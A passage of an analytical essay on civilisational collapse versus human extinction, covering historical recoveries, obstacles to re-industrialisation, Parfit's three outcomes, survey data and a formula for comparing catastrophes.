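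The southern lowlands of the Classic Maya, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, are a closer example of a region that did not recover. People abandoned most of the great cities there between about 800 and 950 AD, and forest still covers much of the area. But Maya cities further north flourished afterwards, people went on farming and writing, and millions speak Mayan languages today.

Archaeologists can also measure how long populations took to recover from past declines. *How long until recovery after collapse* (Jehn, 2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to track populations over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Populations that had declined more often tended to recover faster. Jehn suggests that our civilisation might recover slowly because it has been through so few declines,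 but this is speculative, since the study covers societies very unlike ours.

Recoveries from sudden mass death have been quicker. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the Black Death. The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of its buildings, yet some trains and water pumps were running within days, and the city regained its former population within a decade. American aid after the Second World War was only about 3% of the combined national income of the countries that received it. The economists Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found that by 2002 the heavily bombed districts of Vietnam were no poorer or less literate than the rest.

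In all these cases, most of the world was still functioning. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and Western Europe could buy American machinery. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, the Second World War killed 2.6% of the world's population and Genghis Khan's conquests more than 10%, though the older figure is very uncertain. The historical record is therefore good evidence that people rebuild when they have neighbours to learn from and trade with, but much weaker evidence about recovery from a collapse that happens everywhere at once.

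### Who suffered and who gained

Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, reviewed the rise and fall of more than 400 societies for his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" for a hierarchy in which some people dominate others by controlling energy and labour. He argues that elites extract more and more until inequality, infighting and poor decisions leave the society unable to withstand a war, an epidemic or a drought. He made part of this case earlier in a chapter of the collection *How Worlds Collapse*.

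In Kemp's account, rulers usually lost the most in a collapse, while many of their subjects escaped taxes and forced labour. He cites evidence that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. Later generations remember collapses as disasters partly because the powerful wrote most of the records. The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar argument about early states in *Against the Grain*.

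Taller skeletons after a collapse are compatible with a very high death toll, because the survivors would have had more land each and eaten better. Kemp's point about ordinary people is stronger for collapses in which they could leave the state and keep farming.

Kemp thinks a modern global collapse would be far worse than past ones, for three main reasons. Rulers once fought to keep power with swords or muskets, but some now have nuclear weapons. Most people could once fall back on farming or foraging, but most now have specialised jobs and depend on worldwide supplies of food, fuel and medicine. The threats are also larger, since climate change now affects the whole planet rather than one region.

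Subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, who are now among the poorest people, might have the best chances of surviving. Kemp thinks countries could avoid a global collapse by cutting their arsenals and emissions and becoming more democratic.

### Farming again

Agriculture arose independently in several places, including the Middle East, China and the Americas, so it did not depend on a single lucky invention. Baum and colleagues think survivors would most probably keep it or regain it, with only a small chance of losing it for good. Survivors would know that farming works and would have seeds and animals bred over thousands of years. Some modern crops need particular herbicides to do well, but older varieties do not. Grain also keeps well and is easy to tax, which helped early states to form.

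Survivors would also inherit some poor farmland. Industrial farming has left salt in some soils and thinned others. It has also used up much of the easily mined phosphorus, an important fertiliser. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says this would slow recovery but not prevent it, because people farmed without mined phosphorus for most of history.

Climate could be a bigger obstacle if survivors lost farming completely, since people began to farm only in the present warm and unusually stable period. Warm periods come roughly every 100,000 years and last about 15,000. According to Baum and colleagues, people with mental abilities like ours have lived through three of them and developed farming in one, which suggests a chance of about one in three each time. At that rate, there would be about a 30% chance (two-thirds cubed) that three warm periods in a row would pass without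 farming, a delay of around 300,000 years. Baum and colleagues warn that three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

Climate models suggest that our greenhouse gas emissions will extend the present warm period by about 30,000 to 500,000 years, but the climate may be hotter than any that farmers have known. MacAskill doubts that climate change could directly cause a collapse. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Crooked Timber, 2022) quotes his argument that farmers could adapt, temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics, and frozen land would become usable. His argument is weaker for people trying to recover from a collapse, because they would lack the wealth and trade that make adaptation easier.

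### Industry again

Industry developed independently only once, in Britain. China, India, Greece and Rome had scholars and large trading networks for centuries without industrialising. Historians disagree about why Britain did. Robert Allen emphasises its expensive labour and cheap energy, which made machines worth buying. Joel Mokyr emphasises the scientific revolution, the Enlightenment and institutions that helped entrepreneurs. If industry needed all these conditions at once, they might not come together again after a collapse.

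Baum and colleagues therefore tentatively judge that if industry disappeared, survivors who could farm would have about an even chance of regaining it. They also note that industry's single independent origin is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because industry then spread so fast that no other country had time to invent it separately. The long history of China and Rome without industry is better evidence that it is hard to develop, but neither had an existing example to learn from, as survivors might.

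Survivors would know that engines and electricity were possible. Jehn notes that people often lack the idea for a technology rather than the means to build it. Europeans, for example, could have built the wheelbarrow much earlier than they did. Rodriguez looked for cases in which people had an example of a technology and wanted to copy it but could not, and found only one, a Cold War missile design that foreign spies had stolen. Japan modernised very quickly in the nineteenth century by sending observers abroad and taking foreign machines apart. But Roman concrete buildings stood in plain sight for centuries, and by her account nobody used anything similar until about 1800.

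Books would help survivors if they lasted. Rodriguez thinks the world has about 120,000 libraries. Paper can rot within years in a humid climate but last for centuries in a dry one, so she expects at least dozens of libraries to survive, and hopes people would build printing presses before the books decayed. She had trouble thinking of a vital skill that would vanish if 99% of people died, but thinks some probably would if 99.99% did. Small groups can lose skills between generations because few learners match the best teacher. She gives the example of Tasmanians who are said to have lost the ability to make fire and had to get it from their neighbours.

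### How much coal is left?

Britain's early industry ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned the most accessible deposits. In his essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015), Lewis Dartnell concludes that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult", though he thinks charcoal and water power could partly replace it.

Rodriguez is more optimistic about the coal supply. She says a single American mine, which she thinks is in Montana, has more coal near the surface than people used in the first 60 years of the Industrial Revolution, from about 1770 to 1830. She thinks people have burned closer to 10% of the world's coal than 100%. Most of the remaining coal is harder to reach, but the surface coal could power the machines needed to dig deeper.

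Modern mining could use up such deposits quickly. John Halstead reports in *Should we buy coal mines?* that the world's largest mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, produces 66 million tons a year, about twice what all Britain's mines produced in 1830. So a society rebuilding after a collapse would need little coal by today's standards, but today's mines could soon leave it with little that is easy to reach.

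Halstead's article examined MacAskill's proposal to buy a coal mine and keep the coal in the ground, partly as a reserve for survivors. A commenter on the article estimated that the world uses roughly 1% of its reserves a year and that, on present trends, about 5% of mineable coal might never be extracted. The commenter put the chance that industry would never recover after a collapse at 5%, and guessed that doubling the available fossil fuel would reduce it only to 4.75%. If that is right, coal matters much less than the other obstacles to recovery. A Happier World's summary of MacAskill is more pessimistic, saying that a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise without accessible coal.

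These are guesses, but in all of them the date of the collapse matters. A collapse in the next few decades would leave plenty of coal, while one a century from now might not.

Survivors could use other sources of energy and materials. Brazil already makes a lot of charcoal from wood, and wind and water power are fairly easy to harness. Ruined cities would contain plenty of steel and other refined metals, although these could be hard to work, since even medieval European forges could not melt iron. Baum and colleagues expect each new civilisation to be smaller than the one before, mainly because it would have less fossil fuel, but say they cannot be confident about this.

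Using coal again would also warm the planet further. Rodriguez agrees that a recovering society might depend on coal for too long, or might have too few people to make solar panels and nuclear reactors. She considers this one of the most plausible ways for recovery to stall.

### How long would survivors have to wait?

Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex states and 500 to industrialise, assuming a favourable climate. The 2,500-year figure comes from Wand and Hoyer's study of 23 regions, which found that complexity typically rose for about that long and then levelled off. Most survivors would start with farming, so they could skip the first step.

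Rodriguez thinks recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most, because people would have artefacts and some memory of what was possible. A reader of her study thought that survivors could reach the level of ancient Athens within a century and industrialise perhaps a century after that. The reader assumed that at least one society would have a strong culture of discovery, which Athens had but most ancient cities did not.

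Population growth sets another limit. At a growth rate of *g* a year, a population that has fallen to a share *s* of its former size needs about

t = ln(1/s) / g

years to return to it. If 99.999% of people died and the rest multiplied by 1% a year, the population would recover in about 1,150 years. If 99.9% died and growth was only 0.1% a year, it would take about 6,900. Rodriguez thinks such slow growth is implausible for so long, given how much empty land there would be.

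Natural hazards are rare enough that survivors would probably live through a wait of this length. Humanity's survival record suggests an upper limit of 1 in 87,000 on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. At that rate, the chance would be about 2% over 2,000 years and 6% over 5,000, though the true risk is probably lower. If supereruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, survivors would have about a 25% chance of facing one within 5,000 years, but foragers have lived through several. The risk of extinction would be higher for a group that stayed small or lived in a single region.

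Rodriguez worries more about repeated collapse. People might rebuild, fight another war and collapse again, with less coal and less time each time. Suppose every industrial civilisation has a chance *c* of collapsing before it becomes secure, and survivors have a chance *r* of recovering from each collapse. The chance that humanity eventually becomes secure is then

S = (1 − c) / (1 − cr)

If *r* is 90% and *c* is 50%, *S* is about 91%. If *c* rises to 80% with *r* unchanged, *S* falls to 71%. In reality, *r* would probably fall as resources ran down, lowering *S* further. Humanity's prospects after recovering from one collapse therefore depend heavily on whether the rebuilt world is any safer.

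### A war that makes other risks worse

A nuclear war could also damage humanity's long-term prospects without causing a worldwide collapse. Readers of Jeffrey Ladish's essay on nuclear war objected that he had considered only whether a war would kill everyone within a few decades. They thought the greater danger might be lasting harm to the path of civilisation. Ladish replied that he thought indirect extinction was unlikely too, because people would keep basic survival skills and regain the rest fairly quickly.

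Carl Shulman makes the fullest case for indirect risk. He thinks nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from a war's other effects. A war could wreck international cooperation and the liberal democracy that many countries now have, which he thinks owes a lot to luck. It could also lead a state with a secret biological weapons programme to release its whole arsenal when other countries were least able to respond.

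Shulman's third route is through AI. If a war destroyed the economies of Russia and the NATO countries, along with the supply chains for advanced computer chips, China might dominate the world as powerful AI arrived. Shulman thinks this would greatly raise the chance of a permanent totalitarian state that imposed one ruler's values on everyone. This argument does not depend on a severe nuclear winter.

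Even a small indirect effect could outweigh the direct one. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 1 in 10, as Ord estimates, and a war raised it by a tenth, it would go from 10% to 11%. That increase of one percentage point is 100 times Luke Oman's highest estimate of the chance that a war producing 150 Tg of soot would leave nobody alive. A war could also lower the risk by delaying dangerous technologies or frightening governments into cooperating, as the two world wars did when they helped bring about the League of Nations and the United Nations.

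The researcher Shulman was debating did not accept that the indirect effects are large. He said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to a permanent AI dictatorship this century was below 1 in 100 million. A figure that low is hard to defend because, as he acknowledged, there has been little research on how likely such a dictatorship is. He also thought that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism involves no earlier catastrophe, and asked what evidence there was that a nuclear war would lead to the use of biological weapons.

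His other objection is stronger. He argued that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best ways to limit the immediate damage of a nuclear war were also the best ways to prevent a bad outcome from AI. People worried about AI or dictatorship could work on those problems directly. This is a good reason not to justify every nuclear project by its indirect effects, but it does not show that those effects are small. An estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war should include them, whoever is best placed to reduce them.

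A deep collapse would be less likely to lead to a dictatorship of this kind. In the comments on *Irrecoverable collapse*, one researcher argued that a collapse might increase the risk of global totalitarianism, or of worse values ending up in AI. A reply pointed out that a world government would need advanced technology and organisation, so the world would have to recover first. A deep collapse would also halt AI development for a while. Shulman's AI scenario is therefore most plausible after a war that ruins some powerful countries but leaves others intact.

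If the whole world collapsed and recovered, its values might be different afterwards. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers both extinction after a collapse and permanent collapse unlikely, though he does not rule them out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for humanity's future than today's. For example, a society could regain all its technology but take centuries to abolish slavery again.

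## How does the distinction change priorities?

Governments and charities can't work on every hazard at once, so their priorities depend partly on how much worse they think extinction would be than a collapse with survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who gave the best-known answer, thought most people badly underrate the difference.

### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

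In a world of 8.3 billion people, a war that killed 99% of them would kill about 8.2 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 83 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between these two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because of how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of its possible history could still be ahead.

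Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would, because extinction would prevent a vast amount of happiness. So would people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements in these areas are probably still to come.

The future doesn't have to be worth much for Parfit's ranking to hold, provided that the survivors recover. Let N be the value of the lives of everyone alive today and F the value of humanity's future. A war that kills 99% of people destroys 0.99N, and killing the remaining 1% destroys a further 0.01N plus F. The second loss is greater if F exceeds 0.98N, which is slightly less than the value of the lives of everyone alive today.

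Parfit's ranking assumes that 83 million survivors would have a better than even chance of recovery. If their chance of never recovering is *r*, the first war destroys *r* × F of the future, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining (1 − *r*) × F. At *r* = 10%, killing the survivors destroys nine times as much of the future as the first war. At 50%, both destroy the same amount of the future, so the first war is the bigger step because it kills far more people.

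According to the EA Forum entry *Derek Parfit*, the comparison led many effective altruists to work on reducing the risk of extinction.

### Do most people disagree with Parfit?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and changed 99% dead to 80% to make recovery more believable. They did not say what the catastrophe was. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dead worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead.

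The participants were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. People in the first two groups each read one of five versions, and those in the other two read either the plain version or the one about an excellent future. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

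| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Humanity has a long and excellent future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

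Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and his colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims, since more people agreed with Parfit when the catastrophe harmed zebras, or left people sterile instead of killing them. The American result for sterility could be due to chance. They also think people don't consider the long term unless prompted. Reminding people only that survivors might recover and go on to a long future doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries.

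The last version is weaker evidence for Parfit than it looks, because participants were told that humanity would recover fully from the 80% catastrophe and that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. The results show that most people reach Parfit's conclusion once they accept those assumptions, but not that they believe them. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, the average participant expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

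The percentages also exclude anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which was about a third of the students who read the plain description. Among everyone in the British sample, the reminder still raised agreement from 19% to 39%, so the effect doesn't depend on the exclusions.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that about two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Answers varied more for extinction than for any other issue.

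These priorities don't come from a belief that extinction is very unlikely. The median American estimate was a 5% chance within a century, which implies 415 million expected deaths before counting anyone not yet born, but the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention became the top priority. Giving some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change how they ranked extinction. People may doubt their own estimates or doubt that anyone knows what to do about the risk. The researchers didn't compare extinction with catastrophes that leave survivors, so their results don't show whether people would prioritise one over the other.

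### A formula for comparing catastrophes

The expected loss from a hazard, which is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be, can include both the present and the future:

L = p × [d × N + (e + c × r) × F]

- *p* is the chance that the event happens
- *d* is the average share of people it kills
- *N* is the present population
- *e* is the chance that it causes extinction
- *c* is the chance that it causes a collapse short of extinction
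- *r* is the chance that such a collapse is permanent
- *F* is the value of the future, in the same units as *N*

If F is zero, the formula gives the expected number of deaths. Kent did this calculation for the particle collider whose safety he reviewed. Physicists had argued that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit safe. The population at the time was six billion, so the expected number of deaths could be as high as 120. Few laboratories would call an experiment safe if it might be expected to kill 120 people. Kent estimated that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation hazards, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if future lives were given no value. Counting future lives would make the limit stricter.

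The formula is more informative when used to compare two hazards. The figures in this example are invented, but event A is a little like a nuclear war and event B is a little like an engineered pandemic.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens (*p*) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of people killed (*d*) | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of extinction (*e*) | 0.01% | 20% |
| Chance of collapse (*c*) | 50% | 50% |

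Which event is worse depends on whether the future counts and on how likely survivors are to recover.

| What counts | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 208 million deaths | 37 million deaths | A, by more than five times |
| Only the future, if 2% of collapses are permanent | 0.051% of F | 0.105% of F | B, by about two times |
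| Only the future, if 10% of collapses are permanent | 0.251% of F | 0.125% of F | A, by about two times |

Event A becomes the greater threat to the future when *r* rises above about 4.4%, even though event B is 2,000 times as likely to cause extinction if it happens. A small change in the odds of recovery is therefore enough to reverse their order. When *r* is 2%, doubling the chance of extinction in event A, from 0.01% to 0.02%, would add about 1% to the expected loss of future value, while doubling *r* would nearly double the loss.

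Nobody knows *r* well enough to say whether it is above or below 4.4%. Guesses range from about 5% to about 50% for survivors who had lost all industry, and many collapses would be less severe than that. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit that the future matters most and still put preventing nuclear war first.

The comparison also depends on the size of F. When *r* is 2%, event B is worse overall only if the future is worth more than about 38 times the present population. Below that, event A is worse because it kills more people.

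The formula also ignores the hunger, fear and violence that survivors of a collapse would suffer. It treats a permanent collapse as no better than extinction, which undervalues a world of farmers with reasonably good lives. It also assumes that recovery restores everything, but Haydn Belfield worries that a rebuilt world might have worse values.

### Preventing, containing and surviving a catastrophe

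Cutting the risk of extinction doesn't always require stopping a disaster from starting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making sure that some people survive and recover. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so

chance of extinction = chance it starts × chance it becomes global × chance a global catastrophe kills everyone

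An invented hazard with chances of 10%, 50% and 1% would have a 0.05% chance of causing extinction, the product of the three. Halving any one of them would halve that risk. Removing one percentage point would cut the risk by a tenth if the 10% fell to 9%, by a fiftieth if the 50% fell to 49%, and entirely if the 1% fell to zero. Cotton-Barratt's team therefore advises asking which chance is easiest to halve, and how many times it can be halved.

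The second layer is nearly useless against an asteroid, because a large impact affects the whole world at once. Governments would do more good by spending the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food. The second layer is much more valuable in an epidemic. If cases double every four days, responders who start 20 days earlier would face 1/32 as many cases.

Each layer has a limited number of cheap improvements, so a large budget should be spread across all three layers, though a small budget may do the most good if spent on just one. The rule covers how to divide money between layers for a given hazard, not how to choose between hazards. It also leaves out side effects, such as travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but might also slow research on a treatment.

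The three layers affect expected losses from collapse and extinction differently. Prevention lowers *p*, so it reduces deaths, collapse and extinction together. Containing a disaster lowers *d*, *c* and *e*. The third layer mostly lowers *e* and *r*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reason that strengthening this layer is especially important if survivors would often fail to recover. If even huge destruction barely affects humanity's long-term chances, it makes more sense to concentrate on hazards that could kill every survivor.

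### Which measures serve both outcomes?

| Measure | Helps prevent collapse? | Helps prevent extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Yes, a great deal | A little now, more if arsenals grow |
| Detecting new pathogens early | Yes | Yes, unless the pathogen spreads unnoticed |
| Food that grows with little sunlight | Yes, a great deal | A little |
| Refuges | No | Yes, for some hazards |
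| Stores of seeds, tools and knowledge | No, but they help survivors recover | Mostly later, by shortening the recovery |

Nuclear arms control mainly protects against collapse, since today's arsenals are unlikely to kill everyone. It would matter more for extinction if countries built millions of warheads, as Carl Shulman fears, so a treaty that prevented an arms race could be worth more than one that reduced existing stockpiles.

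Early detection of pathogens helps with many kinds of outbreak, most of which would never threaten civilisation. It is least reliable against the most dangerous kind, a disease with a long incubation period that could spread to most countries before anyone fell ill.

Seaweed farms and other resilient foods could save billions of people after a nuclear winter, which makes them one of the best defences against collapse. They do less to prevent extinction, because keeping the species going would take very little food.

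Refuges are the clearest example of a measure that guards only against extinction, since a shelter for a few thousand people would not keep power stations running. Their value varies greatly between hazards. When *r* is 10%, a perfect refuge that removed all risk of direct extinction would cut the expected loss of future value by 0.2% for event A but by 80% for event B. A refuge might survive an engineered pandemic because nobody would bring the disease in, but it would be much less useful against an enemy that was looking for it.

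Researchers disagree about whether refuges are worth building. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Karim Jebari's proposal for isolated, self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground refuges. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new refuges would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. Beckstead's argument is strong for a short disaster, but a submarine carries only a few months of food, and its crew, often mostly men, is too small to start a population.

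Some protective measures could create new dangers. The technology for deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it, so Toby Ord thinks researching it may be a bad idea.

Preventing smaller disasters can also reduce the risk of extinction. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might kill everyone even if neither would have done so alone. Cotton-Barratt's team compares this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. The airport was crowded only because a terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted planes there, and the crowding disabled a normal safety measure. Similarly, a regional war might kill relatively few people but leave governments unable to cooperate against the next pandemic.

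Most of these measures are therefore worth having whether someone worries more about collapse or extinction. The distinction matters most for refuges, for planning recovery, and for dividing money between work on nuclear war and work on newer threats such as engineered pandemics and AI.

### Do people who may never exist count?

Parfit's argument fails if the absence of future people is not a loss. On the view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, F is zero, and killing 100% of people is only about 1% worse than killing 99%.

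Parfit's main objection to the view that harm must be harm to somebody comes from choices that affect who is born. In a 2016 talk, he imagined a cheap policy that lowers future quality of life and kills many people. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so its victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them. The view therefore implies that the policy was not wrong, which Parfit thought clearly false. He held that such effects are just as bad as they would be if they were worse for particular people, though he acknowledged that not everyone agreed.

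This is a strong argument that we should care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but it is weaker as an argument about extinction. In Parfit's example, people will exist whichever policy we choose, and those living under the cheap one suffer for it, whereas after extinction nobody exists to suffer. Someone could accept his conclusion about the cheap policy and still deny that a world without people is worse than one with happy people in it.

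In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit looked for a theory that would explain why such policies are wrong without implying that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happier one. He acknowledged that he had not found such a theory. He also suggested hiding the problem from people who make decisions about nuclear energy. They might take more care if they believed, wrongly, that a future accident would be worse for its victims than a safer policy.

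Extinction would still matter if only people alive today counted. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 implies 83 million expected deaths in a population of today's size, and the experts' 6% implies about 500 million. But nuclear war would become a higher priority, because it is more likely than most other disasters to kill a large part of humanity. Refuges would become the lowest priority, since they save very few lives.

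### How much future is there to lose?

Another objection is that even if future people count, there probably won't be many of them. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that many who call extinction overwhelmingly important also think the risk is very high. He argues that a high risk makes preventing extinction less valuable, because even if humanity survived this century, it would probably die out soon afterwards.

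In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *q* of extinction. The expected value of the future after this century's risk is included is

F = v × (1 − q) / q

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, it adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, counting this one. That gain is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk starts at 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but the future it protects is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. In this model, even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life.

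This is enough to change the order in the invented example. If the population stays constant and people live for 80 years, each century contains about 1.25 times the present population. A risk of 20% a century then makes F about five times N, far below the 38 at which event B became worse. Event B would be worse only if the risk were below about 3% a century. If the superforecasters' and experts' estimates for this century applied to every later century too, they would fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

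However, few people expect the risk to stay constant. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", when humanity has dangerous technology but has not learned to control it. If the danger passes, the survivors could have an extremely long future. Thorstad agrees that this could make preventing extinction extremely valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century now and later falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk to 18% would be worth 16 centuries if the danger lasted two centuries, about three if it lasted ten, and only a tenth of a century if it lasted fifty.

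He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last a weekend, they should do everything they can to survive it. If it will last a year, they will almost certainly die, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting a short period of danger unconvincing. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but gives few details of how this would reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main threats come from new technology, not from consumption as in Aschenbrenner's model. He also doubts that colonies on Mars would help much against a hostile AI or an engineered disease, which could travel there too.

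The future can matter a great deal even if Thorstad's doubts are not refuted. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and that otherwise it will stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 20 centuries, 200 times as much as in the simplest model. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely case in which the risk falls. Thorstad's argument therefore works only for someone who is very confident that the danger won't end soon. He leaves open whether powerful AI might end it by bringing civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks.

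One objection to Parfit's argument is that even a tiny risk of extinction adds up over a very long time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, illustrates this with a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years. The objection is a reason not to assume a billion-year future, but it doesn't defeat Parfit's argument, because humanity would still last about 100 million years on average at that risk.

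Thorstad also accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worth their cost based only on the benefits to people alive today.

### Who decides what the future is worth?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more to how the field chooses its values than to its arithmetic. They argue that the most influential work on existential risk depends on a vision of a good future shaped by transhumanism, the hope that technology will greatly enhance human beings. Most people might not want that future. Cremer and Kemp would prefer researchers to study what could kill everyone separately from which futures are good, and to involve a much wider public in deciding what to do.

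They also worry that very high stakes could be used to justify pre-emptive wars or authoritarian government. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he called conservative, that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives, or about 1.2 million times the present population. With that value of F, the formula makes a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction worth more than the lives of everyone alive today. A government that took this literally could defend killing billions of people for a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

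A supporter of Parfit can reply that his comparison is about which outcomes are worse, not what anyone may do to avoid them, so a person can think extinction by far the worst outcome and still hold that mass killing is never a permissible way to prevent it. It is also hard to see how a government could know that a war would lower the extinction risk by one in a million rather than raise it. These are good reasons not to act on the formula alone, but the danger remains, because leaders who want a war may ignore them.

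Other critics, such as Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, argue that talk about the end of humanity draws attention away from peoples who are already living through catastrophes, especially Indigenous and marginalised groups. Extinction research need not do this, because preventing wars and epidemics protects those groups too. The objection is stronger against measures that only help prevent extinction. A refuge for a few thousand people would do nothing for the billions left outside, and whoever paid for it would probably choose who got in.

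Giving the public more say would not necessarily reduce spending on preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of the world's income goes towards reducing the risk and what share should. The median answers were 2% and 11%. People tend to name generous figures when a question mentions only one cause, but Ord's observation that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing the risk suggests that actual spending is far below even 2%.
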